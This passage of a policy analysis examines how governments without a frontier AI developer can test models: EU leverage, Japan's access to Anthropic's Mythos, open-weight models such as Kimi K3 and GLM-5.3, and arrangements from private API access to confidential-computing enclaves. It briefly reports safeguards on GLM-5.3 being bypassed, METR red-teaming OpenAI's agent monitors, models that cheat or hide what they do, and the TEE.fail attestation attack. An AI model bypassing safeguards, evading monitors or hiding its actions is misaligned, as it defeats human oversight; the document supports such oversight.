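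The Commission could partly solve this problem by separating its testers from the officials who prepare fines, much as the Tony Blair Institute recommends for Britain.

### Releasing later in Europe, or not at all

A developer could avoid most of these rules by keeping a model off the EU market. But under the Commission's guidelines, as PPC Land describes them, a developer whose model ends up in another company's product remains responsible for the model unless it has explicitly excluded distribution in the EU. An American developer that wanted to leave would therefore also have to stop its business customers from selling products built on the model in the EU.

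Leaving the EU market would usually cost a developer far more than a fine. Suppose the developer with a turnover of €50 billion makes a fifth of it, €10 billion a year, in the EU. The maximum fine of €1.5 billion equals about 55 days of those sales. By leaving, the developer would lose €10 billion in sales every year and give its rivals a chance to win its customers, though it would save the cost of serving them.

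Delaying a release in Europe would cost the company much less than leaving the market. Thirty days of European sales come to about €820 million, and the company would lose only a small part of that, because customers could keep using its older models. It would still have the same duties, but it could launch elsewhere first and finish its European paperwork afterwards. If the AI Office became more demanding, companies would be more likely to delay releases than to leave.

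Delays would harm the EU too. At METR's November rate of progress, a 90-day wait would leave Europeans with models whose time horizons were about 44% shorter than those of the newest models. Their defences would therefore be weaker against attackers who had the new ones. One advantage of a delay is that the AI Office could read American and British test results before European customers got the model.

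The Commission's strongest threat is to ban a model, but a ban would also hurt Europeans, who would lose the model just as if the developer had withdrawn it. The Commission can therefore use a ban to bargain only if the developer would lose more than European customers would, or if the model is dangerous enough that Europe is better off without it. A fine is a more credible threat because European customers would keep the model.

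Events since August don't yet show whether Reynolds was right to warn that legal powers drive models away. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic is reported to have threatened to leave over the October requests, which suggests that developers can tolerate demands for information. But the Commission has not publicly demanded model weights or blocked a release, the actions most likely to make a developer consider leaving.

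The EU's approach works least well for restricted releases such as Mythos 5.1. Anthropic offered the model only to American organisations, so on the narrow reading it never came under the Act, although it was among the most capable hacking tools in the world. Giving a single European bank commercial access through an API would probably have placed it on the EU market. A developer that wants to avoid the AI Office therefore has a reason to exclude European companies from its early defensive programmes, even though those companies may need the model to find their weaknesses before an attacker does.

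## What other governments lose, and what open-weight models give them

Most governments have neither a leading developer nor a market like the EU's, so they can't compel a test and have little to threaten a developer with. Japan, Canada, India, South Korea, Singapore and Australia are all in this position, and Japan's case is the best documented.

### What access these governments have had

Japan got its access through its finance ministry. On 12 May 2026, the finance minister, Satsuki Katayama, said that the US government had built up some cooperation with Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, and was moving towards sharing what it learned with Japan (Financial Services Agency, 2026). The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, had told her that access to Claude Mythos Preview would follow in about two weeks. On 2 June, three weeks later, Katayama announced that the Japanese government and some financial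 institutions now had access to the model, as the two finance ministries had agreed (Financial Services Agency, 2026).

This early access wasn't pre-release testing. Anthropic's first partners had already been using the model for 56 days, and the company released the model's successor, Mythos 5, a week later.

Japan also has an AI Safety Institute, which has agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI. Japan AISI's *米Anthropic社とMOCを締結しました。* (2025) announces a memorandum with Anthropic on exchanging information and good practice in evaluating models. Japan AISI's *米OpenAI社とMOCを締結しました。* (2026) announces a similar memorandum with OpenAI that also covers cybersecurity. Neither summary mentions access to a model. The American agreements of 2024 did provide for access, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*.

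There is little evidence for the other five countries. When Anthropic widened access in June, it said that the new organisations were in more than 15 countries but didn't list them. Free Press Journal's *Anthropic brings its most powerful Mythos AI model to India* names seven: India, Canada, Australia, France, Germany, Japan and South Korea. But access for an organisation in a country doesn't imply access for its government, and the article doesn't show that any of the seven governments ran tests. Singapore isn't among the seven, but it may be among the countries that remain unnamed, which are more than half of the total.

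Canada and Australia have an advantage over the other four because they belong to the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance with the United States, Britain and New Zealand. *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (Uren, 2026) reports that the alliance's cybersecurity agencies jointly warned in June that AI was increasing the speed, scale and sophistication of cyber threats. It isn't publicly known whether the Canadian and Australian governments also receive American test results in private.

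### Warning time

A government without early access has less time to repair its systems before attackers get a similar model. Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for giving Mythos models to defenders, shows how unevenly this time can be distributed. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the programme began on 7 April with 11 outside launch partners, including Apple, Microsoft and JPMorganChase. All 11 are American. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got the model.

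By early June, the partners had found more than 10,000 serious security flaws. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) then announced about 150 new members, including suppliers of power, water and healthcare.

Other countries lose less from this than the list of partners suggests, because when Microsoft fixes Windows, a ministry in Jakarta gets the fix too. But nobody in Glasswing is likely to examine the ministry's own tax software or a regional bank's payment system. Anthropic estimated that for most of the new partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. Singapore has about six million people, so even its most important national systems would rank low on that measure.

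Security fixes also endanger anyone who installs them late, because an attacker can study a fix to find the flaw it repairs. *Open-weight models*, a list of findings from the research group Epoch AI, includes an October report on GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Zhipu AI. The model turned security fixes for Firefox into working attacks on six releases, at roughly $1,000 each. Mozilla had published the fixes but had not yet sent them to users.

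The release of GLM-5.3 also roughly marks the end of the advance warning that Glasswing provided. In a post for Anthropic, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) write that the model, like Mythos Preview, is strong at building complete attacks by itself. In their simulated tests, simple techniques got past its safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time. Anthropic competes with Zhipu and has an interest in this comparison, but CAISI had also found GLM-5.3 to be the most capable open-weight model on cyber tasks.

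The model was available by 17 September, when CAISI published its assessment. The launch partners therefore had at most 163 days with Mythos Preview before attackers could use a comparable model, and Japan had at most 107. Organisations outside the programme had no such head start, although they could install fixes made by others. Anthropic had predicted on 2 June that many other companies would have such models within 6 to 12 months, and at least one company did within three and a half months.

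Pre-release testing would have recovered only a small part of this loss. A government can learn from a test that a dangerous model is coming, but to repair its software, it needs to run the model on its own code, probably for months. Japan also didn't need access to give a general warning. The Financial Services Agency's *Press Conference by KATAYAMA Satsuki, Minister of Finance* (2026) records that on 22 May the regulator asked banks and other institutions to take short-term measures against threats from frontier AI, 11 days before the minister announced access to Mythos.

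If Japan had joined the tests 30 days before the April launch, it could have issued that warning earlier, but its banks would still have been waiting for the model in May. Membership of Glasswing from the start would have helped the banks more. Access became somewhat easier on 6 October, when qualifying security professionals could start applying to Anthropic for one of three levels of access to models including Mythos 5.1.

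### Checking what a developer claims

Other governments also lose the ability to check a developer's safety claims against local conditions. An official in Tokyo who reads a system card learns how the model did on tests that other people chose, often in English. A filter that reliably blocks English requests for help with a weapon may miss the same requests in Japanese. Japan AISI has started to work on this, and in May its director presented a project to build a Japanese benchmark for the safety and security of generative AI (Murakami (2026), in *JAI-Trust*).

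Infrastructure raises the same problem. Japan treats 15 industries, including electricity and water, as critical infrastructure at high risk of attack. Asia News Network's *Japan given access to Anthropic’s Mythos to boost cyber defence* (2026) reports that the government had not disclosed whether any company outside finance could use Mythos. When Japan gained access to an OpenAI model in late May, reporters immediately asked Katayama how power companies and hospitals would benefit from what the banks learned, according to the Financial Services Agency (2026).

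For most failures in a model's filters, a prompt test after release would be enough. Japan can check a public product's filters in Japanese on release day, using an ordinary account. If it finds a gap, the developer can repair it, as Anthropic did with Fable 5 in less than three weeks. Even a few days of exposure could still be serious if the gap concerned biological weapons.

An ordinary account doesn't help a government check claims about what the model can do without its filters. Japan would learn far more about those abilities from a helpful-only version a week after release than from the finished product a week before it. A government that has to choose should therefore prioritize deeper access over earlier access.

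Japan's alternative is to rely on what the US government chooses to share. That information may be good, but Japan would then be checking an American company's claims with the American government's help.

### Influence over release

Governments that don't host a developer also have very little say in whether a model is released, who gets it and when it is withdrawn. Allies saw this when the American export directive of 12 June led Anthropic to shut off Fable 5 and Mythos 5 worldwide. Woodward and Rogoyski point out that the directive made no exceptions for allies at first and followed no published criteria. Companies that used the models through large cloud platforms lost access at the same moment, because the legal duty fell on Anthropic and the platforms couldn't bypass it.

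President Emmanuel Macron of France warned that European governments could not build on models that might be switched off overnight. Japan reacted more calmly. Finance Minister Katayama Satsuki posted online that the understanding between her ministry and the US Treasury was unchanged. In the Financial Services Agency's *Press Conference by KATAYAMA Satsuki, Minister of Finance* (2026), held on 16 June, a reporter raised her post and said that the Japanese government and some financial institutions could still use Mythos. This fits reports that some early partners kept the preview version. Japan's relationship with the Treasury may have protected its access, although only for as long as Washington wanted.

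Woodward and Rogoyski compare the situation with satellite navigation. The United States kept the ability to deny its GPS signal to others in a crisis, and this was enough to make Europe pay for its own system, Galileo, despite decades of alliance. They consider the objection that June was an aberration, since most users had Fable 5 back within weeks, and reply that governments tend to reuse instruments they have tried once. The White House's request in September that companies withhold models from AISI seems to support their reply, though it was a different instrument.

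Pre-release testing would have prevented almost none of this. Britain had tested both models, and the directive still covered Britain. A good tester can persuade a developer to fix a weakness, but the developer and its host state still decide whether to release the model.

A government that wants more say needs something else to bargain with. Woodward and Rogoyski mention the Dutch machines and Taiwanese factories on which advanced chips depend. South Korea, which makes much of the memory that AI computers use, could try to bargain with that supply. Threatening to withhold it over a test would be risky, and it would be more useful as part of a wider agreement on access.

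### What open weights change

A government needs no permission to test an open-weight model. Once it has downloaded the weights and found enough chips to run them, it has every level of access that comes with holding the weights, which developers of closed models refuse to hand over. UK AISI says in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that some of its safety research depends on having model weights.

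Testing is also cheap. AISI estimated that a 100-million-token attack on its simulated corporate network cost about $46 with GLM-5.2, the predecessor of GLM-5.3, so ten attempts would cost about $460. A government that lacks the chips or engineers to run a very large model can start by renting it from a cloud company.

But governments usually get the weights on the day of release, when it is too late to do anything about them. The developer of a closed model can add a filter, ban a user or withdraw the product. None of these measures works on copies of an open model that people have already downloaded. A government that finds a serious danger in an open model can warn its hospitals, but it can't have the model recalled.

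### The Kimi K3 assessment

The Chinese developer Moonshot AI gave others a short time to test Kimi K3 before its weights were due. It offered the model as an online service on 16 July 2026 and promised the weights by 27 July. UK AISI and CAISI published a joint assessment, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), on 23 July, four days before the deadline.

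They ran two main tests. The first, ExploitBench from Carnegie Mellon University, gives a model 41 recent vulnerabilities in V8, the engine that runs code in the Chrome browser, and measures how far it gets towards a working attack. The most serious outcome is arbitrary code execution, in which the attacker can run any program on the target. The second was the 32-step network attack that AISI had given to Mythos Preview in April, with the same token limit and number of attempts.

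| Result | Kimi K3 | GLM-5.2 | Most capable closed American models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 32% | 24% | Significantly higher |
| Arbitrary code execution | 0 of 41 | Not stated | 20 of 41 on average |
| Average step reached on the network | 17 | 11 | 28.5 |
| Complete network attacks | 1 of 10 | Not stated | 6 and 7 of 10 for the best two |

Kimi K3 was well behind the best closed models, especially at the final stage of building an attack. Its one complete run still matters because only four publicly released closed models had managed that before. The safeguards did not stop Kimi K3 from attempting attacks in either test.

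With one success in ten attempts, the 95% confidence interval for the true success rate runs from about 0.3% to 45%. The overall cyber score is based only on ExploitBench, because the way Moonshot hosted the model limited which tests AISI and CAISI could run. They had also switched off the closed models' safeguards, so the comparison is with versions that the public can't use. The network had no defenders and had a planted route through it.

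Moonshot released the weights anyway, under its own licence, according to TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*. The two governments' assessment included no request to wait, and neither government could have forced a company in Beijing to do so. The case shows that a test changes little when nobody has to act on it. The governments did test a model whose developer neither of them hosts, and they did so before the irreversible release of its weights. But the model was already on public sale, so this is a weaker counterexample to the claim about host states than AISI's tests of unreleased American models.

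The tests gave a realistic idea of what attackers would have a few days later. The Australian or Indian government could have run a simpler version of them that week with an ordinary paid account.

### Testing an open model as a stand-in

A government that can't get access to an unreleased closed model could test the best open-weight model and assume the closed one is somewhat better. How well this works depends partly on how far behind the open-weight model is.

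On general ability, open-weight models are about three months behind closed ones. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, calculated that on 3 December the best open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, matched a score that a closed model had reached 93 days earlier. The gap had been 64 days when the weights came out on 4 November. It grows by a day every day until the next open release, so any single figure is soon out of date. Mozilla's *The state of open source AI* (2026) put the lag at about 4.4 months in September, using METR's data on task length.

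The gap on cyber tasks is wider. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* puts GLM-5.3's lag at six to seven months in October. In July, AISI estimated a lag of four to seven months, down from six to ten for most of 2025. Barry and AISI used different tests, so the October figure doesn't show that the gap has grown again.

These estimates may understate how far open models lag. *How far behind are open models?* compared 17 benchmarks and found a lag of four to six months on public ones but eight to ten on private ones, whose questions developers can't see. One likely reason is that some developers tune their models to public questions, on purpose or by accident. A government that tests models on its own secret questions will probably find the larger gap.

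AISI found that the length of cyber tasks models can complete doubles every five months. At that rate, a lag of six or seven months means that closed frontier models can handle tasks 2.3 to 2.6 times as long as an open-weight stand-in can. Raschka adds that developers may have reached the same scores earlier with private models, which are the models that pre-release testing covers. During the weeks when Mythos Preview was used only internally, a stand-in would have been further behind than any public comparison showed.

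Progress also comes in jumps. AISI warns that its estimate doesn't predict whether open models will repeat the large gains that Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 made in April. A government that had tested only GLM-5.2 would have had no particular reason to expect those gains.

A stand-in is even weaker evidence about behaviour. Two models with equal scores can differ in whether they cheat on a task, hide what they are doing or refuse a dangerous request, because these things depend on how each company trained its model. Testing Kimi K3.1 Pro therefore cannot confirm the claims in Anthropic's system card about how Anthropic's model behaves.

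Open models are still worth testing because criminals can run them without safeguards or company monitoring. They are also the best practice material available to an outside government. While practising on them, its staff can build a copy of a national power network, write test questions in Hindi or Korean and learn to inspect activations, so that they are prepared if a developer offers four days of access to a better model.

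The supply of open-weight models may not last. In July 2026, start-ups and companies including Microsoft and Nvidia protested after reports that Washington might restrict Chinese open-weight models. Mozilla says Washington debated a ban and decided against it. Beijing could also restrict the models. Woodward and Rogoyski advise governments to keep their own copies of weights, and enough chips to run them, because a download site can close as easily as an online service. Stored copies will keep working but will gradually become outdated.

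### Whether a country can become a host

Woodward and Rogoyski think no country outside the United States and China is credibly on the way to escaping these disadvantages by building a frontier model independently. They estimate that a cluster of 100,000 AI chips, which they treat as the working unit for frontier training in 2026, costs $3 billion to $5 billion. The United Arab Emirates has reportedly invested about $148 billion in AI since early 2024, but it still depends on American chips and accepts American export conditions.

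Their alternative is to combine several cheaper measures. A country would run open or licensed models on computers it controls, for tens to low hundreds of millions of dollars. It would adapt open models to its own languages, for a few million dollars each, and spend tens of millions a year on testers and other skilled staff. It would also negotiate guarantees of access, share computers with its neighbours and maintain ordinary cyber security. Important organisations would have two AI suppliers, preferably from different producer countries, and an open model in reserve.

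This is mostly good advice, and the figure for testers is realistic, judging by AISI's budget, but following it wouldn't make a country a host. The weakest layer is the guarantee of access, which would include published criteria, advance consultation and exceptions for allies. Allies lacked these in June, and a country with little to offer in return has no obvious way to get them. The testing layer seems the best value, because the same staff can test open models now and closed ones if the government is ever invited to.

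In *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025), Abecassis, Barry and colleagues agree that no middle-sized country can keep up alone, but argue that a group of them could build frontier models together, as European countries built aircraft through Airbus. They note that 87 of the 100 most-cited AI researchers come from, or work in, countries other than the United States and China, and think a well-funded project could attract many of them.

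Money is the main difficulty. The table gives their projections for the leading developer.

| Year | Leading training run | Leading computing cluster |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | $0.5 billion | $3 billion |
| 2026 | $1.1 billion | $5.7 billion |
| 2027 | $2.8 billion | $10.8 billion |
| 2028 | $6.6 billion | $20.6 billion |

The EU's existing and planned public AI computers are worth more than €20 billion by the proposal's estimate, about what one leading cluster would cost in 2028. They would also be spread over many sites and shared with other users. Abecassis and colleagues accept that the partnership couldn't match American spending in the short term, but point out that DeepSeek and the French company Mistral came fairly close to the frontier with much less money. That is a reasonable argument that the partnership could get within a few months of the leaders, but a less convincing one that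 it could catch them. They also note that Meta struggled to reach the frontier despite having plenty of chips and data.

A more basic limit of the proposal, as a route to pre-release testing, is that its members would have every level of access to their own model but none to anyone else's. To study a danger in OpenAI's next model, they would still have to ask OpenAI. They would probably be in a better position to ask, since they would have engineers who had trained something similar and a model to offer in exchange. But they would have spent billions to reach that position, while a testing institute costs tens of millions a year.

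Some members of the partnership would also host its work while others would not. If the computers were in Germany and the researchers in Canada, a Korean official would be no better placed than a foreign official dealing with a company in San Francisco, unless the founding agreement included a right of access.

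## Ways to test without hosting the developer

A government has five main ways to arrange tests of existing frontier models instead of building its own.

| Arrangement | Where the weights are | Deepest access it allows | Who has to agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private connection | Developer's servers | Some white-box tools, through an interface | The developer |
| Testers inside the developer | Developer's servers | Whatever the developer's own staff have | The developer, and the host state if foreigners will see weights or source code |
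| Joint test with the host state's institute | Developer's servers, or a secure site in the host state | Whatever that institute has and will share | The developer and the host state |
| Secured data centre in the outside country | The outside country | Full white-box access and custody | The developer and probably the host state |
| Protected hardware | Either country | Whatever both sides write into the test program | The developer, and probably the host state if the weights go abroad |

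### A private connection

The developer loads the unreleased model onto its servers and creates accounts for named testers. The testers keep their tasks, tools and scoring software on their own computers. Their software sends a prompt, and the developer's servers run the model and return its reply. If the reply is a command, the testers' software carries it out in a simulated network and sends back the result as the next prompt. When the agreed period ends, the developer closes the accounts.

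External access can go well beyond prompting. *Expanding External Access* describes interfaces that offer some grey-box and white-box tools without giving testers access to the parameters. Developers have reason to be careful with these interfaces, because log-probabilities alone can reveal details of a model's size and architecture.

The developer can end the connection at any time. Testers also can't see which model is answering them, though they can check afterwards by repeating some harmless tasks on the released product. But if the model solves about half the tasks and the testers make 200 attempts each time, chance alone can produce a gap of about 10 percentage points between the two success rates, so the check would expose only a substitute that performed very differently from the released model.

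### Testers inside the developer

A government can send people to the developer's offices. The two sides first agree on what the visitors will examine and who decides what they can publish. The developer then vets the visitors and gives them accounts with limited access. It may keep its most sensitive documents in a supervised reading room. *Expanding External Access* notes that other industries routinely use such controls for outside inspections.

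OpenAI allowed something similar in 2026, when two outside researchers, one from METR and one from Redwood Research, had deep access for three weeks. In October, METR described the visit in *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems*. The visit took about 30 working days between the two researchers. A government that sent a team of that size to each of five developers four times a year would need 600 working days, or roughly three full-time staff. That would cost a government very little, but few people are good enough to be worth sending.

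This is the only one of the five that comes close to internal testing in the strict sense, because visitors can watch employees at work and may see unfinished snapshots.

But foreign testers who work in a developer's offices are subject to the host state's law. Showing a British official controlled source code in a San Francisco office would be a deemed export. Under the directive of June 2026, a British team working inside Anthropic would have lost access to Mythos 5 the same evening.

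The visitors may also be unable to share everything they find, because the developer will want to remove trade secrets from their report, as Anthropic did with METR's assessment in the autumn. A government could reduce the damage by agreeing in advance that its ministers will see the full version. Visitors who spend months among friendly engineers may become less critical of them, so it makes sense to rotate the staff.

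### Joint tests with the host state's institute

In a joint test, the outside government's testing institute works with the host state's. The two agree on which risks each will examine, test the same version of the model, and compare results before reporting to the developer.

Britain and the United States have done this. They signed a memorandum in April 2024, and their institutes then tested two models together before release, an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet from Anthropic and OpenAI's o1. Each institute ran its own tests, and both exercises covered biology, cyber attacks and software development. The institutes were still working together in July 2026, when they published their assessment of Kimi K3. Two months later, the White House asked companies to make AISI wait.

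Joint testing lets teams compare independent results. If two teams with different tools get similar scores, the result probably doesn't depend on one team's mistakes. The host state also has less reason to object to a test that its own officials help run.

However, the host state can end a joint test as easily as the developer can. It may also offer a weaker version, in which its own testers run the foreign government's tasks and send back the scores. The foreign government would then learn something about the model but couldn't adjust a prompt or follow up on a strange result.

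A wider group of institutes has existed since 2024. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) lists its members as Britain, the United States, Singapore, South Korea, Japan, Canada, Australia, France, Germany, Italy and the EU's AI Office. The group's first joint exercise, in November 2024, used Llama 3.1 405B, a model whose weights Meta had already published.

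The group is now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and it works mainly on methods. The Paris Call, an international declaration of November 2026, recognises the network's role in making test methods and results easier to compare and more accessible to other countries. This is useful because Hurel and colleagues found that institutes discuss their methods with one another but don't always share them. There is no public sign that the network gives its members access to unreleased models.

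Smaller countries could also rely on AISI. Burnham offered AISI's expertise to other countries on 30 November (Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, 2026). A government such as Singapore's could send AISI its own test questions, or borrow staff to help build a testing team. But AISI could pass on results for unreleased models only if the developers agreed, and developers value its discretion.

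### A secured data centre in the outside country

A government that wants custody of the weights has to build a site to hold them. It would first agree with the developer on a security standard, perhaps RAND's level 4, and let the developer inspect the site. The developer would then send the encrypted weights and engineers to install the software that runs the model. The decryption key could be split between the two sides so that neither could start the model alone. After the test, both sides would watch the staff erase the drives.

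Britain is working on parts of this. In January, the UK government's *Secure AI infrastructure* (2026) announced a research programme run by AISI, the technology department and the National Cyber Security Centre. The programme aims to protect weights and other sensitive assets in large computing sites and make Britain a trusted place to develop and run frontier models. One topic is how to pass information between a highly secure system and a less secure one without letting anything else through. This matters for testing because results have to leave the site without the weights getting out. The document is only a call for ideas from companies and researchers, so a working site is a long way off.

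The arrangement gives the deepest access but exposes the developer to the most risk, for reasons covered earlier. The host state would probably also have to approve it, since sending weights abroad is very likely an export.

Speed is another difficulty. Copying a model may take less than an hour, but getting it to run properly on unfamiliar machines could take days. A developer that changes its model a week before launch would have to send the new version and start again. The site would therefore suit slow research on a stable version better than last-minute tests.

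Unlike the other arrangements, a locked data centre can also prevent anyone abroad from switching the model off, provided the weights are already there and the government can start the model without the developer's key. A developer would probably insist on a two-part key, which would remove this protection.

### Protected hardware that hides both secrets

Ordinary encryption protects a file while it is stored or sent over the internet. To use the file, a computer normally has to decrypt it, and whoever runs the computer can then read it. Confidential computing also protects data while it is in use. The chip keeps the data encrypted in ordinary memory and decrypts it only inside a protected area, or enclave, that even the computer's operator isn't supposed to be able to read.

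The two sides also need to know what is running inside the enclave, which they learn through **remote attestation**. The UK government defines attestation as evidence that a system is running an approved configuration, from the hardware and software up to the model's weights. A test would go roughly as follows.

1. The developer and the government agree on a test program and read its code. Each calculates the program's hash, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters a single character.
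2. The developer encrypts the weights and the government encrypts its questions. Each keeps its own key.
3. The machine starts the program. The hardware records fingerprints of everything it has loaded and signs the list with a secret key that the manufacturer built in.
4. Both sides check the signature with the manufacturer and compare the fingerprints with the ones they agreed on. If everything matches, each sends its key straight into the enclave.
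5. The program runs the test and releases only what both sides have approved, such as a score for the developer and the full answers for the government.

This arrangement keeps the questions hidden from the developer and the weights hidden from the government. The program could also inspect activations or fine-tune the model, if the developer had agreed to it. But AISI adjusts its prompts and tools once it has a model, and here every change to the program would need another round of approval. Prompts would be easier to change, because the program could treat them as data.

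Attestation would also let a government check that the product on sale uses the same weights that were tested remotely. The developer would record the fingerprint of the tested weights, and the government could later ask for proof that the product's weights match it. This would require attestation on the developer's commercial servers too.

### What the pilots have demonstrated

The pilots so far have used small models. In 2024, the non-profit OpenMined described a trial with Anthropic and AISI in *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*. The trial used GPT-2, an old public model, as a stand-in for a secret one. The largest version of GPT-2 has 1.5 billion parameters, while Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion, almost 1,900 times as many.

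Speed doesn't seem to be the main obstacle. In *Confidential Computing on NVIDIA Hopper GPUs*, Zhu, Yin and colleagues (2024) ran models with 8 billion to 70 billion parameters on a protected chip. The protection slowed most typical requests by less than 7%, and the largest model hardly slowed at all.

But each of those models fitted on a single chip. Kimi K3 needs at least 20, and testers of a frontier model would also have to protect the links between chips. In January 2026, the UK government still listed those links as a subject for research. The same month, Nvidia announced a system that extends its protection across a rack of 72 chips, which should have enough memory for a model the size of Kimi K3. The hardware may therefore be nearly ready, but no one is known to have used it to test an unreleased frontier model for a foreign government.

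Other techniques rely on mathematics instead of a trusted chip. With a zero-knowledge proof, a developer can prove that an answer came from a particular model without revealing the weights. *zkLLM* (Sun, Li and Zhang, 2024) reports producing such a proof for a model with 13 billion parameters in under 15 minutes. At 15 minutes each, proofs for a thousand multiple-choice answers would take about ten days on one machine. The developer would also see the questions, because it has to run the model on them.

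*Expanding External Access* said in January that both kinds of privacy tool probably had to become more efficient and easier to operate before anyone could rely on them at scale. For example, an enclave still needed all parties online at the same time.

The most serious doubt is about physical security. In 2025, an attack called TEE.fail used a device built for less than $1,000 to read the traffic between a server's processor and its memory, and extracted the secret keys that some Intel and AMD systems use for attestation. Someone with such a key can make an unprotected machine look protected. The attack requires physical access to the machine, which one of the two sides will usually have. If the server is in California, the developer could try to read the questions, and if it is in London, the government could try to read the weights. A guarded room with staff from both sides would help,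 but the arrangement would then start to resemble the locked data centre.

Both sides also have to trust the chip's manufacturer. Nvidia, Intel and AMD are all American, so the country that hosts most frontier developers also has legal power over the companies that vouch for the hardware. A government that worries about American pressure on Anthropic should probably worry about American pressure on these chipmakers too.

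### An example with secret biological questions

Suppose a government laboratory has written 200 questions from classified research on dangerous pathogens. The questions show which steps in making a weapon are hard, so the government won't let any developer see them. But it wants to know how a new model would answer them with its safeguards off.

A private connection does not keep a government's test questions secret from the developer. Encryption protects the questions in transit, but the developer's servers have to decrypt them before the model can process them. The developer can promise not to keep a copy, but the government has no good way to check.

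The government could instead write a second, unclassified set of questions that requires similar skills. It would run both sets on open-weight models in its own laboratory. If the models that did well on one set also did well on the other, it could send only the unclassified set to the developer and use the model's score to estimate how it would do on the classified set. This method is cheap, and a government could start immediately. The estimate would be least reliable for a model much better than any in the comparison, which is the kind of model the government most wants to test.

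Sending testers to the developer's offices is no better, because even if they watched an engineer turn off the logs, they would still be typing secrets into a company's computer in a foreign country. They would do better to study the developer's own biological test results than to bring secret questions.

In a joint test, the government could share the questions with the host state and keep them from the developer. American officials have suitable facilities. In 2024, the National Nuclear Security Administration, which looks after the country's nuclear warheads, tested an Anthropic model in a top-secret environment to see whether it would reveal dangerous nuclear knowledge. A biological test could work the same way. Britain or Canada might be willing to share such questions with Washington, but India would probably refuse.

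The locked data centre solves the problem completely, because the questions never leave the country. But the developer would have to send a version of the model with no safeguards, which is the worst version to lose. A company seems unlikely to agree to this for the sake of 200 questions.

Protected hardware suits this case best. The test uses only text and needs no internet access or simulated network. With ten attempts at each question and 2,000 tokens per attempt, it would use 4 million tokens, about an eighteenth of the tokens in GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on AISI's hardest network. Software in the enclave could mark multiple-choice answers, and experts in the testing government's own country could read the longer ones. The government would still want to guard the machine because of the TEE.fail attack.

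A government could rehearse this method now, without anyone's permission, by loading Kimi K3 into protected hardware and running the real questions, with one team playing the developer. This wouldn't risk any secret weights, and it would show whether the method works on a model with trillions of parameters.

Even if a perfect test shows that the model gives dangerous answers, the government still has to tell the developer what to fix without revealing the questions. It could name the general topic or hand over the unclassified set, but a vaguer warning makes the model harder to fix.

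### Guarantees from a developer or a host state

All five arrangements need the developer's cooperation, and a determined host state can obstruct any of them, so a government that wants reliable access also needs an agreement. In September 2026, the United States asked companies to make AISI wait. That request is a good test of the options because it was informal.

If Britain had held a binding contract with Anthropic that gave AISI access 20 business days before each release, the company could have told the White House that it was legally obliged to share the model. This might well have been enough to resist a request, but it would not have helped against the export directive of June, since a contract doesn't excuse a company from obeying an order. Developers also have little reason to sign such a contract unless the government offers something in return, such as a large purchase.

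A promise from the American government would address the source of the problem. Britain already had softer promises in the 2024 memorandum and the Technology Prosperity Deal that the two countries signed in September 2025. Both agreements provided for cooperation between the institutes, but they were not treaties and did not stop the request.

A stronger promise would need a time limit. For example, Washington could agree never to ask a developer to delay British tests by more than seven days, and to give its reasons for any delay in writing. Under this rule, AISI could still have had up to 35 days with Claude Mythos Preview, instead of the 12 left by a full 30-day American review. Such a promise would probably have held in September, although the White House could still have asked for a short delay. But an administration can withdraw a promise, and Britain has few ways to punish it for doing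 so.

### Belfield's proposal to use the supply of chips

Belfield proposes a much stronger incentive. A new International AI Agency, modelled on the body that inspects nuclear facilities, would check how each country regulates its frontier developers. Countries without a certified system couldn't import advanced AI chips. The plan starts with a registry that gives every advanced chip its own number, then adds random audits to track where the chips have gone.

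Chips are a good choice for this because few companies make them. According to Belfield, each item on the list of controlled nuclear goods has between 6 and 59 manufacturers, while many steps in the AI supply chain have only one to three. The certified systems would also include independent tests, and institutes would need access to the model, perhaps including its weights, to run them. In time, regulators could block a release. An outside government could also ask for a condition that every certified country let foreign institutes test its developers' models.

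The proposal would not have helped AISI in September, because it puts pressure on countries that import chips, and the United States controls much of the supply. Taiwan and the Netherlands, which American companies also rely on for chips, could in theory apply the rule to the United States. Neither is likely to, least of all Taiwan, which depends on American military support.

Some of the plan is also out of date. Belfield wrote in September 2024, before Trump rescinded President Biden's reporting rules, and described frontier regulation as established American policy. The United States has no federal law that requires testing, so it might itself fail certification. Belfield accepts that such institutions could take years or decades to build, and that the case for them weakens if developers find ways to train frontier models with fewer chips.

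### The Paris Call

The Paris Call for AI safety and security dates from 9 November 2026, so it couldn't have affected the September request. Its wording suggests it wouldn't have made much difference. The text, published as Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), commits developers to supporting tests by qualified independent evaluators "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk". Their support should also be "consistent with existing practices and arrangements".

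The declaration doesn't specify who decides what is appropriate. If Anthropic judged that an American review should come first, it could withhold a model from AISI and still claim to have met its commitment. It could even call the American review an existing arrangement. The commitment also doesn't mention testing before release or name government institutes.

The list of signatories is another weakness. Anadolu Ajansı's *Bazı ülkeler ve teknoloji şirketleri yapay zeka güvenliğine ilişkin bildiri imzaladı* (2026) initially reported six government signatories and said others could still join. The Dutch government's list has nine, including Britain and Japan. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft signed, but the United States, China, Google, Meta and xAI did not. The government that made the September request has therefore made no commitment under the declaration. CeSIA, a French AI safety group,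 complained that the declaration lacks teeth, according to *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026).

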